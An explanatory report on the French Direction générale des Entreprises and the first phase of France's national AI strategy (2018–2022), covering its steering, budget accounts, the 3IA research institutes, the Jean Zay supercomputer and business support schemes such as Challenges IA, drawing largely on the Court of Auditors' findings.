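# France's Direction générale des Entreprises and the first phase of the national AI strategy, 2018–2022

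## The 2018 strategy, its budget and the DGE's place in it

The Direction générale des Entreprises (DGE) is the French economy ministry's directorate for business and industrial policy. In the first phase of France's national strategy for artificial intelligence, from 2018 to 2022, it steered the economic strand, which covered measures for companies that sell or use AI. From March 2020 it also housed the national coordinator, who coordinated the strategy across ministries. Other bodies ran the research, defence and public services strands, and research received the largest share of the money.

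President Emmanuel Macron announced the strategy, called "AI for Humanity", at the Collège de France in Paris on 29 March 2018. The state planned to spend about €1.5 billion on the first phase. It legally committed a little under €1.3 billion, and some payments continued until 2025. The government announced a second phase, on spreading AI through the economy, in November 2021 and a third in February 2025.

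### The Villani report and the four themes

The strategy drew on a report by Cédric Villani, a mathematician and member of parliament whom the government had asked to lead a mission on AI policy. *Donner un sens à l'intelligence artificielle* ("Giving meaning to artificial intelligence") appeared in March 2018, the month of Macron's speech. Villani made proposals on research, access to data, jobs, the environment and ethics. In industrial policy, he wanted the state to concentrate on four sectors: health, transport, the environment, and defence and security.

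Macron's announcement had four themes: strengthening AI research and higher education, opening up more data, supporting the priority sectors, and setting an ethical framework for the technology.

The fullest account of what followed is *La stratégie nationale pour l’intelligence artificielle* (2025), by the Cour des comptes (Court of Auditors), France's independent public audit body. The auditors found that the first phase concentrated on research and left aside most of what the other three themes had promised. They also sorted Villani's recommendations into those the state had mostly carried out in the first phase, those it had mostly carried out in the second, and those still largely to be done. In 2025, seven years after Villani's report, about a third were in the last group, which includes recommendations on which the state had taken some first steps. The auditors drew partly on information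 from the national coordinator, whose own work the audit covered.

The Court opened its inquiry on 21 February 2025 and investigated from March to May. It examined about twenty bodies through site visits and documents, and interviewed about fifty people at length. It sent provisional findings to the administrations concerned, received their written replies, held hearings in September and published in November. For the research strand, it could build on its own April 2023 evaluation. Nobody had made a comparable evaluation of the other strands, so the evidence on the DGE's part of the strategy is weaker than the evidence on research.

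### Who steered what

The DGE works for the minister in charge of the economy, and AI is one of its many responsibilities. Its *Rapport d'activité 2025* (2026) covers tasks such as defending French competitiveness at European level and protecting strategic companies. Under France 2030, the investment plan that Macron announced in October 2021, the DGE coordinates the state's strategies for AI, cloud computing and 5G.

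In the first phase, the DGE was responsible for the economic and industrial strand. Inria, the national computer science research institute, coordinated research. The Court dates that assignment to June 2019, whereas the Ministère de l'Économie's *Stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2021), a press kit issued on 8 November 2021 for the launch of the second phase, dates it to 2018. The armed forces ministry ran defence and security. According to the Court, this strand never worked as part of the strategy and stayed under the ministry's own management. The state's digital directorate, a service of the Prime Minister that took the name Dinum in October 2019, was responsible for public services and data.

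Two operators distributed most of the money, a separate job from steering the strategy's strands. The Agence nationale de la recherche (ANR), which runs competitive research funding, issued calls for projects, convened an international jury and proposed a list of winners to the Prime Minister. It then signed the contracts, paid the grants and had independent experts review results while the projects were running. Bpifrance, the public investment bank, ran most of the schemes for companies. It followed similar steps but used no outside experts or juries, so company projects received less independent scrutiny at selection than research projects did.

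The national coordinator oversaw all of this. The first one took office in February 2018, a month before Macron's speech, and was based in the digital directorate until November 2019. In March 2020 the government moved the post to the DGE because of, by the Court's account, the importance of the industrial strand and of the wider task of getting AI into the economy. According to ActuIA, an AI trade publication, Renaud Vedel held the post at the economy ministry from 9 March 2020, which leaves a gap of more than three months after the first coordinator's term.

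The move made some sense, because the government had presented the economic strand only in July 2019, more than a year after the speech, and the coordinator now joined the people who had to deliver it. But the coordinator also became part of one of the bodies that the post existed to coordinate, with no control over the budgets of the others. The team consisted essentially of the coordinator and one deputy, and it was still that small in the second phase. When the deputy's job fell vacant in 2025, the DGE advertised it in *Adjoint(e) au coordonnateur national pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025).

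The coordinator worked mainly through a steering committee of nine ministries, the digital directorate, Inria, the national health data platform and the general secretariat for investment, which oversees the state's investment programmes under the Prime Minister. The ANR and Bpifrance, which ran the calls for projects, got seats on a new strategic committee in October 2021, three and a half years after the strategy's launch.

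### One budget, three accounts

The Court found that in the first phase the state relied essentially on spending, rather than on regulation, tax or public-private partnerships, and took the money mainly from existing funds. Ministries redirected part of their own budgets. More came from the second and third rounds of the Programme d'investissements d'avenir (PIA), the state's investment programme, and from separate funds for industrial innovation, the modernisation of public services and skills. The aim was to make announcements and start work quickly, without first creating new schemes.

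As a result, nobody could follow the budget closely. There are three accounts of it: the 2018 plan, the economy ministry's November 2021 press kit, and the Court's November 2025 count. The amounts below are in millions of euros, with each strand's share of public money in brackets.

| Strand | Planned at the start | Economy ministry, 2021: public | Economy ministry, 2021: private | Court of Auditors, 2025: committed |
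|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 445 (29%) | 469 (35%) | 59 | 588 (46%) |
| Defence and security | 410 (27%) | 334 (25%) | – | 366 (29%) |
| Public services and data | 154 (10%) | 204 (15%) | – | 204 (16%) |
| Economy | 390 (26%) | 290 (22%) | 245 | 114 (9%) |
| Higher education | 128 (8%) | 46 (3%) | – | 0 (0%) |
| Total | 1,527 | 1,342 | 304 | 1,272 |

The shares are calculated from the amounts. The Court's table shows defence and security at 27% of commitments, but €366 million out of €1,272 million is 29%, and with 27% the column would add up to only 98%. The ministry's public figures by strand add up to €1,343 million, €1 million more than its total, presumably because of rounding.

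The last two accounts give similar totals for public money, with the Court's figure €70 million, or about 5%, below the ministry's. The amounts for individual strands differ far more. The Court counts €119 million more for research than the ministry did and €176 million less for the economy, and these gaps largely cancel out in the total.

Compared with the original plan, research gained €143 million and public services €50 million, while defence lost €44 million. The economic strand lost €276 million, or 71% of its planned state funding, and fell from a quarter of the budget to less than a tenth. Only higher education did worse. The state had set aside €128 million for courses below doctoral level, and the ministry still showed €46 million for them in 2021. The Court found that this strand never went ahead, although the 3IA institutes, the four AI research centres that the strategy created,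 did some teaching.

The Court attributed the largest gaps between the accounts to general-purpose funding. A scheme open to all kinds of innovative projects will finance some AI, and someone then has to decide how much of that funding belongs to the AI strategy. Bpifrance, for instance, backed hundreds of industrial projects with an AI component through a broader competitiveness scheme. The economic strand looks well funded if these projects are counted generously, but less so if the total includes only what clearly belongs to the strategy.

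The matter remains unsettled because the administrations in charge of the budget had not kept full track of what they planned, committed and spent. Officials had great difficulty assembling consistent figures for the auditors, so the Court presents its own count as approximate. The ministry's table does not show whether its sums are plans, commitments or payments, and it dates from more than a year before the phase ended.

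The private funding is even less certain. The Court could not establish a reliable figure for it and found that the government's successive announcements about private contributions followed no rigorous method. This mainly affects the DGE's strand, the economy, which accounts for €245 million of the €304 million in private funding in the press kit. That €245 million is 46% of the strand's €535 million total. Excluding it and using the Court's stricter count of public funds leaves about a fifth of the total.

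The state spent more than €114 million on AI for companies, because some of the research strand served them too. Between 2018 and 2022 the Carnot institutes and the technological research institutes, two networks that do research with industry, committed about €160 million to such work, nearly all of it on AI. That was four times the 2018 forecast, which implies an overshoot of about €120 million. If the Court counted the whole sum under research, as its description of that strand suggests, the overshoot explains most of the €143 million by which research exceeded its plan. Much of the money that appears to have shifted from companies to laboratories may therefore have gone to laboratories working with companies. It did not go through the DGE's strand, which fell €100 million short of its plan even on the ministry's higher figures.

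The OECD gives a total of €1.85 billion, which is higher than in any of the three other accounts, even with the ministry's private money included.

### The case against the steering, and the case for it

The Court criticised the number of bodies involved in steering the strategy. More than twenty were directly involved in coordinating, steering, financing, monitoring or carrying out the first phase, and their roles were not always clearly defined. Steering also weakened over time. The administrations initially collected indicators of progress, but they gradually stopped and adopted no other measure of performance. In its 2023 evaluation, the Court asked for shared objectives and a short list of priority indicators. The government acted on this only in 2024, two years after the first phase had ended.

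This second failing seems the more serious, because without indicators the government had no good way to notice that the economic strand was falling so far behind its plan. It launched the second phase without any overall evaluation of the first, and the third without a thorough evaluation of either. Many policies involve twenty bodies, and some of the coordination between them worked here. The Court reports that many people in the field regard the network of researchers, companies and investors that the coordinators, Inria and Bpifrance built up as one of the strategy's main achievements.

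Using existing funds, on the other hand, could save time because they already had rules, managers and money. The second phase suggests that this helped. The government drew all of that phase's money from France 2030, which made spending easier to follow, but most schemes started only one to three years after they were first announced. By 30 June 2025 the state had paid out €289 million, 35% of the €830 million it had committed. Parts of the first phase moved faster, and the research supercomputer Jean Zay was running in 2019. But the 3IA institutes only really started in 2021, and companies waited sixteen months to hear what the economic strand would contain.

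The government has called the results a success. In the 2021 press kit, the economy ministry argued that the first phase had kept scientific talent in France despite worldwide competition for it, and had made the country more attractive. It listed foreign companies that had opened or enlarged AI laboratories there since 2018, including Google, IBM, Fujitsu and Intel. The list does not show how many of them would have done so anyway, but the Court agrees with the ministry's main claim. It credits the first phase with starting to organise French AI research, opening the computing facilities that researchers needed and helping AI start-ups to grow. Its 2023 evaluation concluded that the priority given to research had kept France from falling behind.

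By February 2025 the government was making a larger claim. The Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle's *Faire de la France une puissance de l'IA* (2025), a press kit for a meeting of ministers, stated that the strategy since 2018 had made France a champion of AI, with more than €2.5 billion invested in research and technology. By the Court's figures, commitments in the first phase plus those in the second up to June 2025 come to only €2.1 billion. The original plan for the first phase and the final budget of the second (€1,527 million and €1,055 million) do add up to more than €2.5 billion. The government may have used a wider definition, but the match suggests that it counted planned spending as money invested.

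### The steering in 2026

The first of the Court's ten recommendations was to replace the coordinator's post with a general secretariat for AI by the end of 2025. The secretariat would report directly to the Prime Minister, hold the AI budget for all ministries, and have authority over the bodies and operators that carry out the policy. The government would give it a proper team by reassigning existing staff. The DGE would remain responsible for companies, under the secretariat's authority.

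The government appears not to have done this. The post of coordinator was vacant when the Court published its report. Guillaume Avrin, who had held the post since January 2023, left in June 2025, according to ActuIA's *Guillaume Avrin steps down as national AI coordinator and joins Arlequin AI*. The deputy Antoine Valentin dated Avrin's departure to July in a written question to the government, *Stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle*, of 14 July 2026. Valentin wrote that nobody steered the strategy for the eight months until a successor arrived in March 2026. He attributed this finding to the Court, but the Court's report came out four months before the successor arrived.

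The state filled the post and so kept the arrangement that the Court wanted to end. Valentin asked what would ensure continuity if the post fell vacant again, and did not mention a general secretariat.

Political responsibility also remains with the economy ministry. Its minister delegate for AI and digital affairs, Anne Le Hénanff, reviewed her first three months in office before the Assemblée nationale in January 2026. On 4 November she answered senators' questions about the government's AI strategy, as Molierac (2026) reported in *Souveraineté et emplois*. In June the ministry set up a directorate for AI and digital affairs to steer the use of AI within the economic and financial ministries. Delpech (2026) attacked the directorate in *Création de la « Direction de l’intelligence artificielle et du numérique »* as one more layer of bureaucracy. It does not replace the national coordinator.

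The DGE has continued to work with companies. In *Appel à manifestation d'intérêt*, dated 30 July 2026, it invited French and European suppliers to propose AI products for a catalogue aimed at small and mid-sized firms. The government wants 80% of these firms to be using AI by 2030.

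## The 3IA research institutes

The state used part of the first phase's research money to set up four *instituts interdisciplinaires d'intelligence artificielle*, or 3IA institutes, in Paris, Nice, Grenoble and Toulouse. The research ministry, the ANR and Inria ran the scheme. The DGE was involved only indirectly, through the national coordinator and the companies that joined the institutes.

### From Villani's proposal to the jury's choice

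Villani had proposed such a network in March 2018. He wanted prestigious research centres under a single label, more advanced training, and closer links between disciplines and between laboratories and industry. The four institutes quoted his proposal in *Premier bilan du réseau des 3IA* (Université Côte d'Azur, 2021), a joint press kit about their first two years.

The ANR opened the competition on 25 July 2018 and gave applicants until 28 September. The ANR's *Instituts interdisciplinaires d'intelligence artificielle* (2018) sets out the terms. The state would support four or five institutes, each on one campus, with 100 to 200 staff and a budget of €10 million to €20 million a year. Applicants had to do research on the core of AI (machine learning and symbolic reasoning, for example), on fields that build on it, such as robotics, and on at least one of the government's priority sectors.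 They also had to plan to at least double the number of students they trained in AI.

The ANR checked the applications and an international jury graded them. A steering committee of state representatives, chaired by the research minister, then drew up a proposed list. The Prime Minister made the final choice after receiving an opinion from the general secretariat for investment. The ANR's description of the procedure does not mention the DGE.

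Twelve sites applied, according to Inria (2019), and four went through to the second round on 6 November 2018. The ANR's *Liste des projets proposés pour la seconde phase* (2018) gives the Paris and Toulouse projects an A+ and the Grenoble and Nice projects an A. The four wrote full proposals and appeared before the jury on 11 April 2019. The jury recommended all of them, with advice on the themes each should favour, and the government announced the result on 24 April. All the eliminations therefore came in the first round, which was based on applications of no more than ten pages plus the researchers' CVs.

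The jury had 13 members, according to the French government's *Lancement de 4 Instituts Interdisciplinaires d'Intelligence Artificielle (3IA)* (2019). Aude Billard of the Swiss university EPFL chaired it, and the members included Michael Jordan of Berkeley and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford. None had a French affiliation, which probably reduced conflicts of interest, since many of the leading French researchers would have had a stake in one of the bids.

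### Who paid and who supervised

The ANR capped the state's new money at a third of each institute's budget. The universities and research bodies behind the institute had to contribute at least another third, in cash, equipment or staff time. Companies were to provide the rest. They had to commit at least 20% of the budget at the time of application, with a target of 33% after three years, and could not receive any of the state's grant.

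In 2018 the state planned to contribute €100 million to the institutes. The French Ministry of Higher Education and Research's *Stratégie nationale de recherche en IA* (2018) gives a total budget of €300 million, including €200 million of state money, presumably because it counts contributions from public universities and laboratories. By April 2019 the state's grant was €75 million for an initial four years, all from the PIA. The government described this as a minimum and expected the total, including the partners' shares, to be at least €225 million. ActuIA put the total at €251.5 million in December 2021.

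The government announced the €75 million without a breakdown by institute, but the institutes' total budgets give some idea of the split. MIAI, the Grenoble institute, expected about €65 million over four years. The Nice institute planned for €50 million, later €51.5 million, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Modèle économique 3IA Côte d'Azur*, a deputy's question with the ministry's reply. Under the rule of thirds, the state could have granted at most about €22 million to Grenoble and €17 million to Nice. Subtracting the Grenoble and Nice budgets from ActuIA's total leaves roughly €135 million for Paris and Toulouse together.

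The institutes signed their funding agreements in the summer of 2020, more than a year after the jury's decision, and the Cour des comptes says they really started in 2021. The Nice institute, however, dates its start to 1 September 2019, and the Toulouse and Paris institutes held a robotics workshop that October. The Court's date probably refers to when the funded research was fully under way. Four years is a short term for the label if the research takes nearly two years to reach that point.

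The ANR handled the grants and Inria coordinated the network. Inria also had an interest in three of the institutes, as the first host of the one in Paris and a partner in those in Nice and Grenoble. The outside jury limited this conflict of interest at selection, and the French government planned for the same jury to evaluate the institutes again after two years.

The DGE housed the national coordinator by the time the agreements were signed, so it could follow the institutes through the strategy's steering committee. The institutes' work with companies also overlapped with the DGE's own strand of the strategy, but neither connection gave it control of the scheme. For the programme that replaced the institutes, the Court lists the ANR as operator, Inria as lead and two directorates of the research ministry as monitors, and does not mention the DGE.

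### What a chair paid for

The institutes organised most of their research around chairs. A 3IA chair was a temporary grant to a researcher and did not in itself create a permanent professorship. The institute proposed the holder, and the jury had to approve the choice. Researchers from the public partners stayed attached to their own university or research body and gave half or all of their working time to the institute. The chair paid for doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers and technical support. Holders also had to do some teaching. The state financed part of the cost and, separately, topped up the companies' contributions, up to a ceiling.

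A chair gave a researcher already working in France a team and some time to lead it, so the 150 chairs were not all new posts.

| Institute | First host | Chairs | Priority applications in 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PR[AI]RIE, Paris | Inria | 48 | Health, transport, environment |
| 3IA Côte d'Azur, Nice | Université Côte d'Azur | 47 | Health, regional development |
| MIAI, Grenoble | Université Grenoble Alpes | 31 | Health, environment, energy |
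| ANITI, Toulouse | Université fédérale Toulouse Midi-Pyrénées | 24 | Transport, environment, health |

PR[AI]RIE brought together Inria, the national research centre CNRS, the Institut Pasteur and two Paris universities. Its chairs ranged from machine learning and language processing to biology and statistical physics. ANITI had a narrower programme focused on "hybrid" AI, which combines learning from data with models that can express constraints and reason logically. It aimed to make AI reliable enough for critical uses such as aircraft, and Airbus was one of its partners.

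MIAI's work ranged from chips and embedded systems to software, and it also studied the legal and ethical problems of AI. It had the broadest industrial base that the sources describe. Its 55 companies, 32 of them start-ups or small and medium-sized firms, together paid €5.8 million a year. Over four years that comes to about €23 million, or 36% of the planned budget, above the ANR's target. The Nice institute concentrated on medicine, biology and "smart territories". In early 2021 it set up a shared pool of engineers to test tools and build prototypes with companies.

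### Results, as the institutes and Inria count them

The Court cites Inria's estimates that the network brought together more than 500 researchers in four years and funded nearly 500 doctoral and postdoctoral researchers. The network trained more than 13,000 people a year and had over 150 partners, mostly companies. The Court adds that the institutes formed more than a hundred industrial partnerships.

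These figures measure the network's size but give little indication of what it added. Most of the 500 researchers already had jobs, and "trained" can cover anything from a doctorate to a short course. The counts also use different units. In 2021 Grenoble alone claimed more than 100 projects with over 70 private partners, about as many as the Court's figure for partnerships across all four institutes. In December 2021 ActuIA reported 563 academic researchers, 454 funded doctoral and postdoctoral researchers and 168 partner companies. Inria's later totals are barely different, so either the network reached its full size quickly or the estimates rest on old data.

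Three of the institutes reported growth in AI teaching in their joint press kit. Nice reported a third more AI students in two years and Toulouse 70% more, with nearly 3,400 in all. Grenoble said it had already passed its target of doubling its AI graduates from 700 to 1,400 by 2022. Part of the rise came from adding AI modules to existing courses.

### The chairs outside the institutes

To include the rest of the country, the government announced two further calls in April 2019, of about €20 million each, for individual chairs and doctoral programmes at other sites. The ANR received 173 proposals for chairs and aimed to fund 34 in 2019, according to the PNRIA (2019), the national AI research programme. Eventually 43 were funded, four of them co-financed by the defence innovation agency. The ministry had planned 40 chairs outside the institutes and 150 inside, so the state met its target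 for chairs outside them.

Many of the 43 went to three groups in the Paris region: DATAIA at Université Paris-Saclay, Hi! PARIS at the Institut Polytechnique de Paris and the business school HEC, and SCAI at Sorbonne Université. The strategy also paid for about 300 doctoral contracts, and about a hundred doctoral students worked on their theses in companies.

### Jean Zay and BLOOM

The CNRS operates the supercomputer Jean Zay on the Paris-Saclay campus for Genci, the national body for high-performance computing. It opened in 2019 with a capacity of 16 petaflop/s (a petaflop/s is a million billion operations a second), compared with 200 for the American machine Summit. The government had called Jean Zay the second most powerful AI supercomputer in Europe. That may have been true on some measure of AI capacity, but the Court ranks it behind the Swiss Piz Daint, with 25 petaflop/s, and the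 Italian Marconi 100, with 22.

Genci and its partners extended Jean Zay in March and November 2020 and again in June 2022, when it reached 37 petaflop/s, still less than a fifth the size of Summit. Each time, researchers asked for more computing time than it could provide. Access is free for open research, which accounts for most of its use, so French researchers can use it without paying a cloud provider. A network of engineers at Jean Zay and four regional centres helps users adapt their programs. According to the Court, this combination of machine and support staff helped to inspire the European Commission's later "AI factories".

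The best-known result is BLOOM, a large language model that the BigScience research project trained on Jean Zay and released in 2022. The Court rates its performance as similar to GPT-3's, which OpenAI had released in 2020. France did not turn BLOOM into anything comparable to ChatGPT. According to the Court, this was because nobody followed the project closely enough to bring together companies and money on the necessary scale.

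That is plausible, though money and management may not have been enough to match OpenAI. The state's planning failed more clearly. From late 2021, research bodies designed a €73 million research programme for the strategy's second phase. Despite a wide consultation of scientists, generative AI did not emerge as a priority, while BigScience was preparing a large language model on a public French computer.

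### The Court's two verdicts

In its 2023 evaluation, the Court found that France had avoided falling behind and that French institutions had not treated AI as a discipline before the strategy. It wanted closer cooperation between the centres and clearer roles for those with and without the 3IA label. It also considered four years of funding too short, noting that comparable German centres receive longer support.

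In 2025 it also criticized the selection, arguing that the jury had looked more at the merits of the projects than at the strength of the institutions behind them, which a private investor would have examined. This may have led the jury to pass over major universities such as Paris-Saclay and to choose research directions that risked being out of date by the time the institutes started work.

This criticism is stronger on the delay than on the selection criteria. The ANR's criteria did include the number of leading researchers, past publications and partners' commitments, all of which describe an institution as much as a project. Choosing by reputation would also have favoured the largest universities almost automatically. But AI did change a great deal between the applications of 2018 and the start in 2021. Paris-Saclay still received chairs from the separate call and has Jean Zay on its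 campus.

The government had wanted to attract the world's best researchers, but only 8% of the institutes' chairs, about 12 people, are international. The Court found that efforts such as the "Choose France" scheme fell short of their ambitions, and reports that some of those involved blamed low salaries and a lack of help with settling in. In 2021, though, the institutes had pointed to the prestigious foreign researchers they had recruited. A dozen good appointments can matter to a laboratory without making much difference nationally. The strategy may have done better at its first aim, keeping people who would otherwise have left, but nobody has published a count of them.

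### Did the institutes cause the gains?

France rose from fifth in the world in 2021 to third in 2023 on the research, training and infrastructure parts of Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy ranking, and from thirteenth to fifth in the Global AI Index between September 2024 and September 2025. The rise in the Global AI Index is poor evidence of the institutes' effect because it was so sudden and came so long after they opened. The Stanford result fits the institutes' dates better, but it covers the whole country. Over the same years the CNRS, Inria and the CEA, the atomic and alternative energies research body, expanded their AI work well beyond what the strategy paid for.

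Headcounts are also inconclusive. The research ministry counted more than 5,000 AI researchers in France in 2018, and the Court counted more than 4,000 in 2025. The number has surely not fallen, so the ministry and the Court must have used different definitions.

The label's effect is also hard to isolate because the jury chose sites that were already among the strongest in the country, and these would have published papers and attracted companies in any case. A fair test would compare them with similar sites that did not get the label, but no such study appears in the Court's evidence. The three Paris-region groups that had chairs but no label allow a rough comparison. All three won funding in the second phase, and Hi! PARIS received €70 million, as much as Grenoble and more than three times as much as Nice or Toulouse. This suggests that a strong site could develop without being a 3IA institute,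 although the state was paying for chairs at the Paris-region groups too.

The evidence shows only that the institutes paid for several hundred young researchers and gave companies a place to work with them. The Court's judgement that French research would have declined without the institutes is reasonable but untested.

### From institutes to IA Clusters

The institutes' label lasted four years, which left their future open. In spring 2023 Philippe Pradal, a deputy, asked the research minister what would become of the one in Nice. The answer was the "IA Clusters" programme, which the government had announced in November 2021 and for which candidates had submitted bids about a year later. The state committed the first money only in November 2024 and had to provide bridging funds to keep the institutes running. By then it had cut the programme's budget from €450 million to €360 million and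 its duration from seven years to five.

The state chose nine clusters with the help of another international jury. The table uses the Court's figures. Its last column appears to give private money as a percentage of the state's grant, since two of the figures exceed 100%.

| Cluster | Status in the first phase | State grant | Private co-funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| PR[AI]RIE-PSAI, Paris | 3IA institute | €75m | 33% |
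| MIAI, Grenoble | 3IA institute | €70m | 36% |
| Hi! PARIS | Chairs, no label | €70m | 43% |
| PostGenAI@Paris (Sorbonne) | Chairs, no label | €35m | 42% |
| ENACT, Lorraine and Strasbourg | None | €30m | 48% |
| DATAIA, Paris-Saclay | Chairs, no label | €20m | 220% |
| ANITI, Toulouse | 3IA institute | €20m | 20% |
| 3IA Côte d'Azur, Nice | 3IA institute | €20m | 222% |
| SequoIA, Rennes | None | €20m | 45% |

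The four former institutes' combined state funding rises from about €19 million a year to €37 million, most of it for Paris and Grenoble. The Court finds that private co-funding exceeded expectations, because the minimum was only 20%. But only Nice and Paris-Saclay would meet the 2018 standard, under which companies were eventually to match the state's contribution.

The clusters have a stronger teaching mission than the institutes had. They aim to train 101,600 people a year by 2030, up from 39,200 in 2023. The Paris cluster plans an international bachelor's degree and a master's in AI and society, and wants to help create 50 technology companies by 2030, according to News Tank's *IA Cluster de Paris a Nice les premiers projets laureats detailles* (2024). Toulouse plans to train 450 specialists a year. The first measurement of results is scheduled for 2026, according to the ANR's timetable.

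The clusters also addressed part of the Court's 2023 evaluation. The Court considers that the state has carried out four of its seven recommendations. The state clarified the roles and funding of the centres, adopted indicators, set up a committee at Inria to follow the research strand, and began to assess the environmental impact of each scheme. Two of these verdicts are generous, because the Court had asked for a charter and a catalogue of good environmental practice, and had criticised four-year funding as too short, a problem that a fifth year does little to fix.

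The state has partly carried out two more. It now has a budget document for the strategy, but not for all public spending on AI. It has also created a common label for some AI courses, though there is no single map of them. It has not acted on the seventh, which was to forecast how many teachers and researchers with AI skills the country needs and to plan their training.

The clusters' grants pay mainly for temporary contracts and hourly teaching, so universities would have to fund permanent posts from their own budgets, while competing for staff with companies that pay far more. The government planned a €40 million programme of chairs for universities that create such posts, but postponed it to the third phase of the strategy.

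## The DGE's support for businesses in the priority sectors

While the ANR and Inria were setting up the research institutes, the DGE was trying to find out what kept French companies from using AI. Together with the government's regional development commission and Tech'in France, a software trade body, it commissioned a study from the consultancy Atawao. The result was Pipame's *Intelligence artificielle* (2019), part of a series of state-sponsored studies of economic trends.

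The consultants ranked the sectors that AI was likely to affect most and examined four in depth: health, transport, energy and the environment, and manufacturing. The DGE's press release, *Publication de l'étude Pipame « Intelligence artificielle »* (2019), gives the number of ranked sectors as 14, but one item on its list is "chapter summary", so there were probably 13. The first three sectors examined in depth matched Villani's priorities, but his fourth was defence and security, not manufacturing.

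Atawao wanted the state to make large datasets easier to obtain and to let companies test AI on a realistic scale, for example in a whole hospital or city. It also proposed a protected market for start-ups and support for digital assistants aimed at the general public.

### The economic strand of July 2019

Five months later, the government presented its measures in *L'intelligence artificielle au service des entreprises*, a press kit from the Ministère de l'Économie et des Finances that drew on the study. The press kit identified three obstacles: AI suppliers struggled to convince investors, potential business users knew too little about the available products and doubted that the investment would pay off, and developers lacked data. The DGE was therefore to strengthen French suppliers, spread AI to companies of all kinds and develop a market in data.

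The ministry announced €5 million for Challenges IA, €100 million for three Grands Défis and €250 million from the PIA for large AI projects. The measures did not include a protected market or city-sized test zones. Christel Fiorina coordinated the strand at the DGE, where she headed an office that also covered broadcasting, video games and esports. The DGE set up a network with the state's regional economic offices to share local initiatives.

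The €250 million appears to have been meant for research and development projects, although the ministry presented it as its way of spreading AI through the economy. Such projects mainly help companies already building AI, so a firm that doubted whether AI was worth buying had much less to gain.

### Challenges IA

Challenges IA brought suppliers and users together directly. A company or public body, called the sponsor, set a problem and provided data. A start-up or other small firm, called the winner, then had three to twelve months to build a solution. The PIA funded the scheme, the DGE steered it and Bpifrance ran it. The PIA had already funded similar competitions on big data in 2014 and on digital technology in 2015.

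Bpifrance first hired a contractor for each of Villani's four sectors, including Care Insight for health and the consultancy Wavestone for the environment. The contractors helped sponsors define their problems and prepare their data free of charge. Private sponsors received no other support. Public sponsors could ask for half their costs, up to €50,000 per challenge, under the third-round rules set out in the Programme d'investissements d'avenir's *Sponsors des challenges intelligence artificielle* (2021).

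The Programme d'investissements d'avenir's *Challenges intelligence artificielle* (2019) sets out the conditions for winners. They had to be small or medium-sized companies registered in France, with fewer than 250 staff. The state paid up to 45% of a small company's costs and up to 35% of a medium-sized one's, with a ceiling of €100,000. It could advance 70% of the grant and paid the rest after a final report.

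The contractor and the sponsor drew up a shortlist. They, Bpifrance and state officials then interviewed the candidates. A committee of ministries and Bpifrance made the final funding decision. Winners kept the intellectual property in what they built. The state did not want to subsidise custom work for large companies, and hoped that winners would sell their prototypes more widely.

The first call for sponsors, the Programme d'investissements d'avenir's *Sponsors des challenges intelligence artificielle* (2019), opened on 14 March 2019. In July the ministry announced that it had selected nine challenges, but it described only eight, and the September call for winners covered the same eight. Thales wanted a camera to spot damaged pantographs, the arms that collect electricity from the wires above a train. Toulouse's university hospital wanted to anonymise health data so that it could share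 them. The national radio spectrum agency wanted to predict which transmitter sites most needed an inspection. According to ActuIA, a small company called Ezako won that challenge.

The state planned 40 challenges over three years, ten in each sector, with a new round every six months. The April 2021 call for sponsors was the third, but would have been the fifth on that timetable. The target was still 40. About a dozen challenges took place. If each had a single winner, the grants to winners totalled at most €1.3 million.

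The Ministère de l'Économie and the Cour des comptes give different figures for participation in the challenges. In November 2021, the ministry counted 13 challenges, with 21 companies and five public bodies. The Court gives "about a dozen" challenges, with ten companies and seven public bodies. The ministry's total of 26 participants is two per challenge, so it probably counted both sponsors and winners. The Court's total of 17 is too low to include both and too high for one sponsor per challenge, and the Court does not explain it.

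The DGE's own evaluation found that the scheme performed poorly. According to the Court, sponsors adopted the technology in only about one in ten of the dozen challenges. This was because nobody had rigorously assessed whether the solutions were robust enough for their intended use.

Most challenges were meant to end in a proof of concept, a prototype showing that an idea can work, but a buyer needs to know much more than that. Before relying on the pantograph camera, a railway would want to know how often it missed real damage or raised false alarms, and whether it worked in rain, at night and on trains that were not in its library of images. A demonstration on the sponsor's own data could leave most of these questions unanswered.

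The rules did not require an independent test, and a project of a few months left little time for one. By 2021 the selectors were considering whether a sponsor had criteria for measuring success, and winners had to report their results. Bpifrance could also organise demonstration days. The state was funding work on test methods separately, through the Grand Défi on trustworthy AI. If the DGE's explanation is right, running all 40 challenges would have produced more prototypes but few more users.

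The low rate may have had other causes. Private sponsors contributed data and staff time but did not have to buy anything, so they could withdraw with little loss. The one-in-ten figure is also imprecise because there were only a dozen cases, and the Court gives no rate for comparable schemes. It also does not report whether winners sold their products to other customers, which was one of the scheme's aims. But the DGE's *Rapport d'activité 2018* gives the purpose of Challenges IA as encouraging companies to take up AI, and by that standard the scheme failed.

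### Data pooling and advice for smaller firms

The DGE began working on the data shortage before the study appeared. In September 2018 it invited companies to propose ways of pooling private data for AI. It received 75 replies and interviewed 15 of the project leaders. It used what it learned to design a call for projects, which Bpifrance ran with PIA money from July 2019.

Applicants could build a shared database or leave the data with their owners and give others access through a software interface. They had to use open formats, show that AI developers wanted the data, and be able to operate without state aid within three years. The call was open to all sectors. The PNRIA newsletter gave the deadline as 29 January 2020.

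By November 2021 the state had backed four major projects. AgDataHub pooled agricultural data, IACargo worked on logistics, VoiceLab worked on speech processing, and Aleia was a general platform offering AI as a service. Only IACargo clearly belonged to one of Villani's priority sectors. The ministry listed all four as achievements but did not report how many companies used them or whether they could cover their own costs. The Court does not discuss them in its account of the economic strand.

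Bpifrance offered a "data and AI diagnosis" to companies that did not know where to begin. *Stratégie nationale sur l'Intelligence Artificielle* (2019), a presentation on the economic strand by the state's regional economic office, DREETS Centre-Val de Loire, describes the scheme. Any company registered in France with up to 2,000 employees could apply. A consultant from Bpifrance's approved list spent three to ten days examining how the company could use its own data or its customers'. The work cost €3,000 to €10,000 before tax, and Bpifrance paid half.

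The subsidy was therefore between €1,500 and €5,000. That suited a company still deciding whether AI was worthwhile, and it directly addressed the second obstacle in the ministry's list. But it covered only advice, so a company that received a promising diagnosis still had to find the money to act on it.

The same presentation lists two other forms of help for users of AI, a programme for modernising factories and a tax deduction. Neither was specific to AI. The deduction let small and medium-sized firms write off an extra 40% of their spending on items such as robots, 3D printing and connected sensors.

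### Industrial research and the medical Grand Défi

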